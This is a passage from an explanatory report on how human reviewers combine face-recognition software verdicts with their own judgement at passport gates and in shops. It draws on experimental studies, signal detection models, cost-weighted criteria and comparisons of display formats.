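Fifteen of the 160 scored 100 percent with the aid, correcting both of its errors and accepting every correct verdict. They had also scored above average without it. Some may have been lucky, because the test was fairly easy and each person took it only once, so a perfect score may not be a reliable way for an employer to choose recruits.

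### Do professionals do better?

Nearly all of these participants were students or people who took part for a small payment. Ng (2024), in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, compared 28 face-matching professionals with 28 novices of similar age and sex. Most of the professionals were forensic facial examiners, and the others included facial reviewers and police investigators. For each of 40 pairs of faces, participants gave an answer, saw a verdict attributed to an AI system of unknown reliability, rated their trust in it from 0 to 100, and answered again. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

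| | Correct when the verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Trust when it was right | Trust when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% | 55 | 35 |
| Novices | 87.5% | 68.2% | 72 | 52 |

The professionals trusted the verdicts less and did better than the novices when the verdicts were right. When the verdicts were wrong, their accuracy fell by 24 points, and the two groups no longer differed reliably. Both groups gave lower trust ratings to the wrong verdicts, so they had some idea which ones to doubt, but this did not fully protect them from error.

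This is evidence that experts can also be misled by wrong verdicts. It is weaker evidence about guards and gate officers, who usually have much less training than a forensic examiner. No organisation would knowingly install software that was wrong half of the time, and professionals who expect a good system may trust it more than those in Ng's experiment did.

### How far the results carry over to work

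The volunteers had little reason to try hard. Carragher and Hancock paid theirs £2.50 for about 18 minutes, and wrong answers didn't affect any real travellers. Officers have more at stake, but passport officers did no better than untrained people in several of the tests described earlier, so experience and responsibility alone may not change much.

Staff also work in conditions that the experiments left out. Fysh and Bindemann note that one officer may supervise up to seven gates at once. But an officer can ask a question, examine a second document or call a colleague, and participants could do none of these.

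The mix of cases at work is also very different from the mix in most of the experiments, where half of the pairs showed different people and "same" and "different" verdicts were equally reliable. At work, the chance that a verdict is right depends heavily on whether it is "same" or "different". The last three rows of this table come from the gate and shop examples.

| Verdict | How often it is right |
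|---|---|
| Either verdict in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment | 98 in 100 |
| Either verdict in Howard and colleagues' experiment | 50 in 100 |
| The gate accepts a traveller | More than 999 in 1,000 |
| The gate refuses a traveller | 5 in 100 |
| The shop's system gives an alert | 42 in 100 |

An officer may therefore see thousands of correct acceptances before the system wrongly accepts an impostor. Judging by the third group of Kent students, who had seen no errors for 140 pairs, she could be more likely to let that impostor through than most of the laboratory results suggest. She could develop the opposite habit with refusals. Howard and colleagues warn that operators may get used to explaining away non-matches, because nearly all of them have an innocent cause such as bad lighting. That habit would help the one refused traveller in 21 who is an impostor.

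The errors were also artificial. Fysh and Bindemann, and Howard and colleagues, assigned wrong verdicts without using an algorithm. Carragher and Hancock started with a real algorithm, but it classified all 168 of their pairs correctly, so for most of the experiments they reversed its verdicts on the pairs that scored closest to the threshold. This is more realistic, since an algorithm is most likely to get those pairs wrong, but none of them was difficult enough to cause a real error.

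Real false matches may be harder for people to catch, especially when the threshold is strict, as Edakoth and colleagues found. More hopefully, Carragher and Hancock found only a weak link between how similar their algorithm rated two different people and how hard human viewers found it to tell them apart. Some impostors who come closest to fooling a machine may therefore be easy for an officer to spot, provided the gate's green light hasn't already influenced her.

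The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Wrong verdicts misled students, volunteers and professionals, on paper and on screen, with good and bad aids. A shop would have to measure how often they would mislead its own guards.

### Why "trust it more" and "trust it less" are both poor instructions

Trusting the machine more would have been good advice in most of these experiments if only the score mattered. Anyone who copied every verdict in Hua and colleagues' experiment would have scored 92.3 percent. But a checker who copies every verdict catches none of the machine's errors, so there is no point in employing one.

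If staff always followed the system's verdict, those in the shop would also approach 50 innocent customers every ten days, and those at the gate would treat every refused traveller as a suspect.

Telling staff to trust the software less causes a different problem. If an officer at the gate starts to doubt the software and wrongly overrules one in 100 of its correct acceptances, she would stop about 98 honest people out of 10,000 travellers. If all ten impostors had chosen the best-matching passport from 1,000, about six would have passed the software. Catching half of those six would mean three correct stops alongside the 98 wrong ones. If the impostors carried random passports, she would almost certainly catch nobody.

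Telling operators to trust the aid more, or to trust it less, changes how they respond to every verdict, right or wrong. The 21 people who both accepted an error and overruled a correct verdict needed to trust the aid more on one pair and less on another. A manager can give more specific advice for each type of verdict. Most refusals at the gate and most alerts in the shop are false, while nearly all acceptances at the gate are correct. The operator still needs evidence beyond the verdict to identify the few refusals or alerts that are correct.

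## Comparing the assumed decision model with what operators do

An organisation that promises "a human checks every match" is relying on an *assumed decision model*, the rule its designers assume an operator uses to combine the machine's verdict with her own judgement. Mueller and colleagues explain that for the pair to do better than either alone, the operator has to correct the machine's errors and defer to it when she is wrong. She can't see which of them is wrong, so she has to weigh each one's evidence by its reliability. Psychologists have written this rule and several cruder ones as formulas, which they use to predict how accurate the pair should be under each rule. Researchers can then check which prediction is closest to people's actual scores.

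### Seven rules for combining two judgements

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) sets out seven rules. In the table, H is a hit rate, the share of same-person pairs judged "same". The subscripts o and m stand for the operator and the machine.

| Rule | What the operator does | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Picks at random when she and the machine disagree | H = ½(Hₒ + Hₘ) |
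| Probability matching | Follows the machine as often as it is right (R), and otherwise her own view | H = R × Hₘ + (1 − R) × Hₒ |
| One "same" is enough | Answers "same" unless both judge "different" | H = 1 − (1 − Hₒ)(1 − Hₘ) |
| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive of the two | d' = the larger of d'ₒ and d'ₘ |
| Contingent cutoff | Moves her criterion after each verdict | H = Hₘ × H₊ + (1 − Hₘ) × H₋ |
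| Uniform weighting | Gives the two strengths of evidence equal weight | d' = (d'ₒ + d'ₘ) / √2 |
| Optimal weighting | Weights each strength of evidence by its sensitivity | d' = √(d'ₒ² + d'ₘ²) |

When a rule gives the pair's hit rate, H, replacing the hit rates in the rule with false alarm rates gives the pair's false alarm rate. These two rates for the pair determine its d'.

The *contingent cutoff* rule, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, suits a machine that gives only a yes-or-no verdict. The operator forms an impression of how alike the faces are and answers "same" if it passes her cutoff. After a "same" verdict she needs less resemblance, and after a "different" verdict she needs more. H₊ and H₋ are her hit rates in those two situations. If p is the chance that the faces match, given the verdict, and both kinds of error are equally bad, her ideal criterion is:

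c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'ₒ

*Optimal weighting* needs more information from the machine, because the operator has to see how strong its evidence is. When the operator's evidence and the machine's are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the averages of the bell curves for same-person and different-person pairs are d'ₒ apart for the operator and d'ₘ apart for the machine. If the operator multiplies each piece of evidence by its own d' and adds the results, the averages are d'ₒ² + d'ₘ² apart and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing the distance between the averages by the standard deviation gives a combined d' of √(d'ₒ² + d'ₘ²).

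### One case worked through

Suppose that half of the pairs show the same person, and that the operator alone is right on 80 percent of pairs and the machine on 93 percent. Suppose also that each is equally accurate on matching and non-matching pairs, and that their errors are independent. The operator's d' is then 1.68 and the machine's is 2.95.

| Rule | Correct | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 80.0% | 1.68 |
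| Coin flip | 86.5% | 2.21 |
| Probability matching | 92.1% | 2.82 |
| One "same" is enough | 86.5% | 2.85 |
| Best decides (the machine alone) | 93.0% | 2.95 |
| Contingent cutoff, ideal | 93.9% | 3.09 |
| Uniform weighting | 94.9% | 3.28 |
| Optimal weighting | 95.5% | 3.40 |

The coin flip's accuracy is the average of 80 and 93 percent. For the contingent cutoff, p is 0.93 after a "same" verdict, so the ideal criterion is ln(0.07/0.93)/1.68, or −1.54. After a "different" verdict it is +1.54. Accepting a pair on a single "same" verdict has a higher d' than the coin flip but gets no more pairs right, because it accepts 26 percent of different-person pairs and refuses only 1.4 percent of same-person pairs.

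### How little an ideal checker adds

In 1,000 pairs, this machine makes 70 mistakes. An operator using the ideal criterion would correct 17 of them and wrongly overrule 8 correct verdicts, a net gain of 9. She would let the other 53 errors pass, which is right if the aim is the most correct answers, since looking for more errors would mean overruling additional correct verdicts.

Her contribution depends on how good the machine is. The table keeps her own accuracy at 80 percent and changes the machine's.

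| Machine alone | With ideal use of its verdicts | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80.7% | 0.7 points |
| 80% | 86.3% | 6.3 points |
| 93% | 93.9% | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 99.01% | 0.01 points |

With the 99 percent machine, the best possible checker of 10,000 pairs would correct about 3 of the machine's 100 errors and overrule about 2 of its correct verdicts. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found the same pattern when they calculated the greatest possible gain for many combinations of operator and aid. The gain was largest when operator and aid were about equally sensitive. Two detectors that each had a d' of 1 could reach a combined d' of about 1.3.

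A human check may therefore have been much more useful when the software was about as good as the staff. Organisations that keep the check after the software improves can't assume it is still as useful.

### When both err on the same faces

These gains also depend on the operator's errors being independent of the machine's. Suppose the pairs that the 93 percent machine gets wrong are also hard for the operator, so that she would get only half of those 70 right on her own. With the same criterion, she would correct about 4 errors and still overrule 8 correct answers, so she and the machine together would do slightly worse than the machine alone.

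Optimal weighting suffers as well. If r is the correlation between the operator's evidence and the machine's, within each type of pair, the formula becomes:

d' = √[(d'ₒ² + d'ₘ² − 2r × d'ₒ × d'ₘ) / (1 − r²)]

When r is 0.3, the best possible accuracy falls from 95.5 to 93.7 percent. When r is 0.57, it falls to 93 percent, so the operator does not improve accuracy.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe evidence as separate cues, some of which the person and the AI share. In their model, an ideal user always gains from combining her cues with the AI's, unless the AI already has all of hers. A user who forgets about the overlap counts the shared cues twice. For instance, if a traveller's jaw closely matches the passport photograph, the software has probably already scored the resemblance, so the officer should not treat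 it as new evidence of a match.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much the errors of staff who check faces overlap with the algorithm's. The reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study were less sensitive to the false matches that passed strict thresholds, which suggests some overlap. Carragher and Hancock found only a weak link between which pairs are hard for algorithms and which are hard for people. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a critical correlation between errors, above which no rule using the two answers and their confidence can beat the better judge. But their simple formula for it applies only to judges who do little better than chance, so it doesn't cover accurate face matchers.

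Evidence that the machine never sees, such as a second document, avoids the problem of overlap.

### What people did with a 93 percent reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested the seven rules on a task that did not involve faces. Participants looked at a square of blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. The split was 52 to 48, so the task was hard. In the cover story, they were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral with an aid that tested each sample's chemistry. The researchers truthfully told them that the aid was right 93 percent of the time, and participants learned after each answer whether it was correct.

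The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants. In the first, the aid gave a colour and a number showing the strength of its evidence, and in the second it gave only the colour. The third repeated the first, but participants gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for a wrong one. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, after practising both.

On average, people were right about 84 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the aid, so they would have done better by copying its answers. The next table combines the three experiments. A positive number means the rule predicted a higher d' than people achieved.

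| Rule | Predicted d' minus actual d' |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | +0.92 |
| Contingent cutoff, ideal | +0.69 |
| One "yes" is enough | +0.46 |
| Best decides | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 |

People's scores came closest to probability matching and beat only the coin flip. Showing people the strength of the aid's evidence made no measurable difference. Using this information well could have taken them far above what the colour alone allowed, but their d' rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that showed the strength and by 0.55 in the one that did not. Bartlett (2018) also tried other formats in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, but people remained just as inefficient. The points also made little difference.

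Other comparisons suggest that the problem extends beyond this task. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. People may combine their judgements better with one another than with machines. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020), human-machine pairs were much less efficient than pairs of people. But Howard and colleagues describe a face-matching study by Dowsett and colleagues in which pairs of people did no better than their better member or did worse than would be possible if the two members' errors were independent.

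### The same shortfall with faces

Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, applied the same approach to the data from Carragher and Hancock's five experiments. People's performance was again closest to the least efficient rules.

The coin flip gives a quick check because it always predicts the average of the two accuracies, even when the errors are correlated. For the six groups with accurate aids in those experiments, it predicts scores between 82.9 and 86.9 percent. The participants scored between 81.2 and 86.6 percent, and no group scored above its prediction. For Hua and colleagues' experiment, the coin flip predicts 78.8 percent, and people's final answers were 78.9 percent correct.

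This doesn't mean that anyone chose at random, because one person who follows every verdict and another who ignores every verdict produce the same average. The coin flip model also fails for Carragher and Hancock's least accurate aid, where it predicts about 65 percent but people scored about 74 percent. For a good machine, though, a manager will probably estimate the pair's accuracy much better by assuming it falls about halfway between the person's and the machine's than by assuming that the human check adds to the machine's accuracy.

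Another approach is to treat people as judging whether the machine's advice is correct. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this by measuring how often people take correct advice when their own answer is wrong, and how often they take wrong advice when their own answer is right. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, these rates were about 49 and 40 percent. That gives a d' of only about 0.2, which means people could hardly tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice.

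An older analysis, *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, concludes from this kind of arithmetic that people who can't tell when they or the aid are likely to be wrong would do better to routinely accept the advice, or routinely ignore it, than to consider it each time.

### The sluggish criterion

Bartlett and McCarley also measured how far people moved their criterion after each verdict. The ideal positions were −1.19 and +1.19, but people moved only about halfway, to around −0.54 and +0.60. Earlier studies had found the same pattern, which psychologists call a *sluggish* shift.

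Applied to the worked example, a half-sized shift has a large effect. These are the results for 1,000 pairs:

| How far the operator shifts | Machine's 70 errors corrected | Machine's 930 correct verdicts overruled | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 56 | 186 | 800 |
| Half the ideal distance | 37 | 50 | 917 |
| The ideal distance | 17 | 8 | 939 |
| Copies every verdict | 0 | 0 | 930 |

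The sluggish operator corrects twice as many errors as the ideal one, and her employer may well praise her for it. But she also overrules 50 of the machine's correct verdicts, so the two together do worse than the machine alone. She would need to shift about two-thirds as far as the ideal operator to match the machine.

A rule of *discrete deference* fitted the data as well as a sluggish shift did. Under this rule, a person settles some disagreements by adopting the aid's answer, however sure she is of her own. The rule fitted only if people's rates of deference were spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought this unlikely and preferred the sluggish shift. Hua and colleagues' results offer some support for the sluggish shift, since their participants switched much more readily after a guess than after an answer they felt sure of.

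Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested the two explanations against each other in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. In two experiments, participants judged from uncertain numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the task was harder for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which a person sometimes shifts their criterion and sometimes defers to the aid.

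If gate officers behave in the same way, the promise that a human checks every match is partly untrue. For some passengers, the officer would compare the faces but give the machine's result too little weight, and for others she wouldn't use her own comparison at all. No one could tell from her overall accuracy how often each happens. The experiment used numbers rather than faces, so this mixture is plausible for face checking but unconfirmed.

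### Better machines, less efficient use

Evidence suggests that people rely on a machine less appropriately as it improves. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants worked with an aid that was 60, 85 or 96 percent reliable. The two better aids improved their performance and the 60 percent aid did not. But participants came closest to ideal use with the 60 percent aid and fell far short of it with the 96 percent aid.

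Part of the explanation is that a nearly useless aid is easy to use well, because ignoring it is nearly ideal. In the earlier example, an operator who is right 80 percent of the time loses only 0.7 percentage points by ignoring a machine that is 60 percent accurate, but almost 14 by ignoring one that is 93 percent accurate.

Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants. People fell furthest short of ideal use when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they most needed it. They did not increase their reliance enough as the aid became more reliable or the task became harder.

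Good face-matching software used to check strangers' faces meets both conditions. A buyer who upgrades it may therefore see less improvement than they would expect from the supplier's figures. If the machine's accuracy rises from 93 to 99 percent while the operator's stays at 80, the coin-flip model predicts that the pair's accuracy will rise from 86.5 to only 89.5 percent.

### When overruling the machine is reasonable

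All the ideal rules assume that the operator knows how reliable the machine is and wants as many correct answers as possible. An operator at work may have good reasons to depart from both.

An operator may doubt the stated reliability. Bartlett and McCarley's participants used an aid that was 93 percent accurate, but by the formula for the ideal criterion, their shifts were about right for one that was 78 percent accurate. They had little reason to discount the aid this much, since they were given its true accuracy and plenty of feedback. A guard who hears that his system is "99.98 percent accurate" has more reason, because the figure may not apply to alerts, his cameras or his customers. If more than half of the alerts he has followed up were false, it is sensible for him to discount the official figure.

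Some distrust can also make up for another mistake. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who counts shared evidence twice can become more accurate by giving the AI less weight. Kong and colleagues also analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, and estimated that they gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with the stronger of two AI systems and by almost nothing with the weaker one. The task was very different from comparing faces, but the result is a reason not to assume that more trust always helps.

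Expecting blame can also move operators away from the ideal rule. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to measure how much a person contributes to an outcome beyond what the automation does. It finds that this share is often low, even when the person formally has major duties. In the worked example, the ideal checker changes only 25 verdicts in 1,000, but if an impostor gets through, her managers may still ask why she didn't notice. An officer who expects to take the blame has a reason to demand more resemblance than the ideal rule would, while a guard who can say afterwards that "the system flagged him" has a reason to follow the alert.

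Finally, one kind of error may be much worse than the other.

### How unequal costs move the ideal criterion

Suppose that wrongly answering "same" costs k times as much as wrongly answering "different", and that correct answers cost nothing. The operator should answer "same" when the expected cost of doing so is lower:

P(different people) × k < P(same person) × 1

Both probabilities take account of the machine's verdict and of what she sees. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as requiring the likelihood ratio of her own evidence to exceed:

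β* = [(1 − p) / p] × k

Here p is again the chance of a match after the verdict but before she looks. With bell curves, the ideal criterion is:

c* = ln(β*) / d'ₒ

When k is 1, this is the formula given earlier, which also appears in *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to *Leaving money on the table*.

Suppose accepting an impostor is ten times as bad as refusing an honest person. After a "same" verdict from the 93 percent machine, the ideal criterion moves from −1.54 to −0.17, so the operator should judge the faces almost as if she had seen no verdict. After a "different" verdict, it moves from +1.54 to +2.91, and she should almost never overrule the machine. In 10,000 pairs, half of them showing different people, the machine gives 5,000 "same" verdicts, of which 350 are wrong. The table shows what happens to those 5,000, counting one point for each honest person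 refused and ten for each impostor accepted.

| What the operator does | Honest people refused | Impostors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the machine | 0 | 350 | 3,500 |
| Uses the ideal criterion for equal costs | 40 | 265 | about 2,690 |
| Uses the ideal criterion for these costs | 726 | 88 | about 1,600 |

The operator in the last row makes the most mistakes but has the lowest cost. An experiment that counted only correct answers would classify her behaviour as disuse.

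Unequal costs can't explain the laboratory results, though, because they move both criteria in the same direction (here, both rise by 1.37). Bartlett and McCarley's participants kept their criteria too close to zero after either verdict, so the two criteria were off in opposite directions, as one would expect from people who underrate the aid. In the third experiment, both errors also carried the same five-point penalty.

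Impostors are rare at a real gate, which shifts the ideal criterion strongly the other way. If each impostor has chosen the best match from 1,000 passports, about one accepted traveller in 1,550 is an impostor. The officer should judge accepted travellers by a neutral criterion only if letting an impostor through is about 1,550 times as bad as wrongly stopping an honest traveller. If it is 100 times as bad, her ideal criterion is −1.63. Out of 10,000 travellers, she would then wrongly stop about 66 and catch one or two of the six impostors whom the software had accepted. This assumes a d' of 1.68, which may be too high for impostors who have picked a lookalike's passport.

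In the shop, 36 of 86 alerts are right, and a guard who answers "same" approaches the customer. If both errors are equally bad, a guard with the same d' should use a criterion of +0.20. He would approach about 27 of the 36 listed people and 7 or 8 of the 50 innocent customers. If wrongly approaching an innocent customer is five times as bad as failing to approach a listed person, the ideal criterion is +1.15. He would then approach about 14 listed people and one innocent customer, and would be right not to act on well over half of the correct alerts.

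An employer can't tell whether a guard like this is using the system badly until it has decided how bad each type of error is. If it leaves that decision to the guard, he is likely to judge the errors by how they affect him. He has to face a customer he wrongly accuses, but he doesn't pay for goods stolen from the shop.

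## Choosing what the screen shows

Even when an employer has decided how bad each kind of error is, the guard still has to work out from his screen how likely an alert is to be right. Suppose the shop's system, which uses the invented scoring scale and a threshold of 87.5, gives an alert with a score of 90. About 12 percent of alerts with that score point to the right person. A designer could show this alert in at least eight ways, and most of them would make it look much more likely to be right than it is.

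### One alert in eight formats

| Format | What the guard sees | What he may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Match" | This is the person on the list |
| Raw score | "90" | There is a 90 percent chance that it is |
| Score with the threshold marked | "90 (alerts start at 87.5)" | 90 is nearly as strong as 95 |
| Graded band | "Lower band" | Every alert in the band is equally weak |
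| Words | "Strong match" | It is almost certainly the right person |
| Likelihood ratio | "163,000 times as common when the faces belong to one person" | The odds are 163,000 to 1 that it is the right person |
| Past counts | "5 of the last 51 alerts like this were right" | This one isn't worth checking |
| Nothing until he has judged | Two photographs | They probably match, or nobody would have sent them |

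A verdict shown without its score is quick to read, but staff can't see how far the score was above the threshold. Alerts with scores of 88 and 100 look the same, although those at 88 are right 4 percent of the time and those at 100 are right 98 percent of the time.

A raw score gives the guard this information only if he knows the supplier's scale. Marking the threshold shows him that 90 is a narrow pass, but not how quickly the evidence strengthens above 90. Going from 90 to 95 raises the chance that the alert is right from 12 to 72 percent, while going from 95 to 100 adds only another 26 percentage points.

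Bands do some of this work for him. If the shop divides its alerts at a score of 92.5, ten days should look roughly like this:

| Band | Right alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (87.5 to 92.5) | 5 | 46 | 10% |
| Upper (above 92.5) | 31 | 4 | 89% |

The difference is large enough to matter to a guard, but the edge between the bands is artificial. A score of 92.6 falls in the upper band, yet an alert with that score has only about a 38 percent chance of being correct. The figures also depend on the assumed bell curves, so a real shop should set its bands using the results of alerts it has followed up.

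If the screen shows words instead of numbers, someone has to define each word. Sampson, a non-executive director of Facewatch and former UK biometrics commissioner, describes a live system in *Is tech blaming making facial recognition a victim of its own success?* as giving shop staff a "confidence assessment" that a person is on the watchlist. A guard would need to know whether "high confidence" describes the resemblance between two photographs or the chance that the customer is on the list. If the supplier labels a likelihood ratio of 163,000 "strong", the label suits the passport gate, where that ratio makes a genuine match nearly certain, but in the shop it would describe an alert that is wrong seven times out of eight.

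The likelihood ratio is the correct measure of the evidence if the supplier has calibrated the scores properly. But the guard would still have to combine a ratio of 163,000 with starting odds of one to 1.25 million, which is too much to ask of someone watching a door.

A count of how many past alerts were correct already accounts for the base rate. But with 5 correct alerts out of 51, the long-run share of correct alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 percent.

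If the screen hides the software's result for each pair of faces until the operator has made her own judgment, the result can't influence her first impression of that pair. This is possible at a staffed passport desk but harder in a shop, where the guard hears an alert only when the software has declared a match.

### A score compared with a bare verdict

Mueller and colleagues tested two of these formats under conditions closer to those at a London passport desk than most earlier experiments had used. They recruited Londoners and assembled 160 pairs of men's faces, with an ethnic mix based on the city's census. Only 16 pairs (10 percent) showed two different men. They used the actual output of a research algorithm, which was right on all 160 pairs. They told participants that about 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been more than 99.9 percent accurate on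 other faces.

Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then rated it again when it was shown with the algorithm's output. In the first experiment, 54 people saw the similarity score and knew the threshold. In the second, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". Sensitivity rose by almost the same amount in both. Nobody got every pair right, although anyone could have by copying the algorithm.

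People who saw bare verdicts set their criterion further towards "match" than people who saw scores, and so missed more mismatches. This bias appeared even in their first ratings, before they saw the verdict on that pair, so judging first did not protect them from habits formed on earlier pairs. It was already strong in the first 40 pairs. Nine out of ten verdicts were "match", and people seem to have learned to expect that verdict. Those who saw scores shifted in the same direction, but more slowly and less far.

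A third experiment casts doubt on whether bare verdicts caused the lean. Another 111 Londoners judged the same faces without hearing anything about an algorithm, and they leaned towards "match" about as much as the people who saw bare verdicts. The score may therefore have reduced a lean that people already had, while the verdict left it about the same. Mueller and colleagues also ran the experiments one after another instead of assigning participants to them at random, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

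When mismatches are rare, some bias towards answering "same" is right unless accepting an impostor is far worse than delaying an honest traveller, so reducing that bias does not always improve decisions.

### Confidence near the threshold

The score had a clearer effect on confidence. Mueller and colleagues measured how far each person's rating moved after they saw the output, as a share of how far it could have moved. A move from 4 ("guess same") to 5 ("think same") counts as 0.5, because the rating could have risen two steps and rose one.

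When the screen showed scores, people's confidence changed most on pairs that were easy for the algorithm and much less on pairs near the threshold. The correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for matching pairs and 0.63 for mismatches, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When the screen showed only the verdict, the correlations were −0.11 and 0.06. People's confidence then rose by about the same amount whether a pair was near the threshold or far from it, so they were overconfident about the pairs near it.

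An operator can't make up for a missing score by looking harder at the photographs. In the third experiment, people's ratings of how similar the faces looked had a correlation of only 0.54 with the algorithm's scores for matching pairs and 0.43 for mismatched pairs. Many pairs that the algorithm scores as borderline look clear to a person.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that users should always see the similarity score. That is a fair recommendation for a passport desk, but operators most need the score when the algorithm is wrong, and in the experiment it never was. Doubting a pair near the threshold therefore never helped. A real system's errors should cluster near the threshold, so a score could direct operators' attention to the right pairs. The experiment did not test whether it would also help them find the errors among those pairs.

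It is also uncertain whether rescaling the displayed score helped. The algorithm's threshold was 0.3, and the researchers thought 0.5 would be easier to understand, so they stretched raw scores from −0.1 to 0.3 over the range 0 to 0.5 and squeezed those from 0.3 to 1 into 0.5 to 1. They did not compare this scale with the original, and they suggest that future work should.

On the new scale, displayed scores of 0.45 and 0.55 look equally far from the threshold, but they represent raw scores of 0.26 and 0.37, which are 0.04 below and 0.07 above the raw threshold of 0.30. Showing the threshold as 0.5 may also lead people to read the score as a probability, with 0.5 as an even chance. A bar with a line at the threshold and no numbers might avoid that mistake, but it would also need testing.

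### Why a better format may not produce better decisions

If people used a score well, they should get better at telling matches from mismatches. One possible reason they don't is that the number is in the wrong form. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), participants again judged images of blue and orange dots with a 93 percent reliable aid. The aid always gave a colour and showed how strong its evidence was. Two experiments showed this strength as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and a third used words, alone or with a visual display.

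People performed about equally well with every format. Their sensitivity stayed close to the predictions of some of the least efficient rules for combining two judgements. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format is unlikely to improve people's use of an aid dramatically.

The Londoners' sensitivity was also about the same in both formats, but their criterion and confidence differed. A person can respond to a weak score by being less ready to say "same" without getting better at seeing which faces differ. The format can therefore change which errors staff make even if it doesn't reduce the total. That change may be worthwhile for an agency that wants to catch more impostors and will accept more delays for honest travellers. A supplier who promises that a redesigned screen will make staff more accurate needs separate evidence.

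According to Mueller and colleagues, Carragher and Hancock also found no extra benefit from adding a score to a verdict. But their participants could answer only "same" or "different", so a change in confidence would not have shown up.

### Alarms with more than one level

Graded alerts may also help busy staff see which alert deserves attention first, as Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). An ordinary alarm sounds whenever a measurement crosses a threshold, while a *likelihood alarm* has several levels that show the operator how probable it is that something is wrong.

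Participants kept up a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal. A graded alarm used colours in one version and synthetic speech in the other. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

Wiczorek and Manzey later compared graded alarms with ordinary ones in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). People trusted the graded alarms more, followed them more often and did better on both their tasks. They did best when they could also check the underlying data.

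These results don't contradict the dot experiments, which measured how well people combined an aid's evidence with their own. A guard who also watches the tills has to decide when to interrupt that work to check an alert. Two bands could help him decide even if they made him no better at comparing faces, though no face-matching study has confirmed this. In the shop, a guard who checked only upper-band alerts would skip 46 false alerts in ten days but also 5 correct ones.

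### Telling reviewers how often the software is right

A screen can also show the system's overall accuracy. Barragan, Howard and colleagues tested whether this makes people less inclined to follow wrong verdicts (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions...*, 2022).

In a first experiment, 150 volunteers in and around Maryland judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw the faces alone. Others saw them labelled "same person" or "different people", with or without a digital mask over the lower part of one face. The labels supposedly came from an algorithm but were right only half of the time. Masks lowered accuracy from about 80 percent to between 63 and 70 percent. They also more than doubled the labels' effect on people's criterion (their tendency to answer "same" or "different"), from a shift of 0.21 to one of 0.45. People felt just as confident with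 masks as without them.

In a second study, with 497 new volunteers, Barragan and colleagues told one group that the algorithm was right 65 percent of the time and told another that the figure was 95 percent. The percentage also stayed on the screen beside each masked pair. The labels were still right only half the time. A control group saw unmasked faces without labels.

| Stated accuracy | Strangers called "same" after a "different" label | Strangers called "same" after a "same" label | Gap in criterion |
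|---|---|---|---|
| None (first study) | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| 65% | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |

The labels influenced people less when they saw an accuracy rate, and Barragan and colleagues recommend making reviewers aware that algorithms make errors. But overall accuracy did not improve, and the first two columns of percentages show a problem for shops, where a false alert is a "same" label on two strangers. People wrongly accepted 33 percent of those pairs without a stated rate and 29 or 32 percent with one, a difference well within the margin of error. The labels had less influence mostly because "different" labels no longer made people as cautious.

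The comparison with the first study is also weak because that study involved only 50 people and took place separately. The gap for the 65 percent group was significantly smaller than in the first study, but the gap for the 95 percent group was not. The effects of the two stated rates did not differ reliably either.

People shifted their criterion much less than the stated rates would justify. By the formula for the ideal criterion, someone with a d' of 1 would have a criterion gap of about 1.2 if they believed an aid was right 65 percent of the time, and about 5.9 if they believed it was right 95 percent of the time. Yet people seemed to believe the false rates they were given, because when the researchers asked afterwards how accurate the algorithm had been, their estimates were generally in line with those rates.

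A guard may believe a supplier's "99.98 percent" figure even if it doesn't apply to alerts, which is a reason to be careful about putting it on his screen.

### The "100 percent match" in Reno

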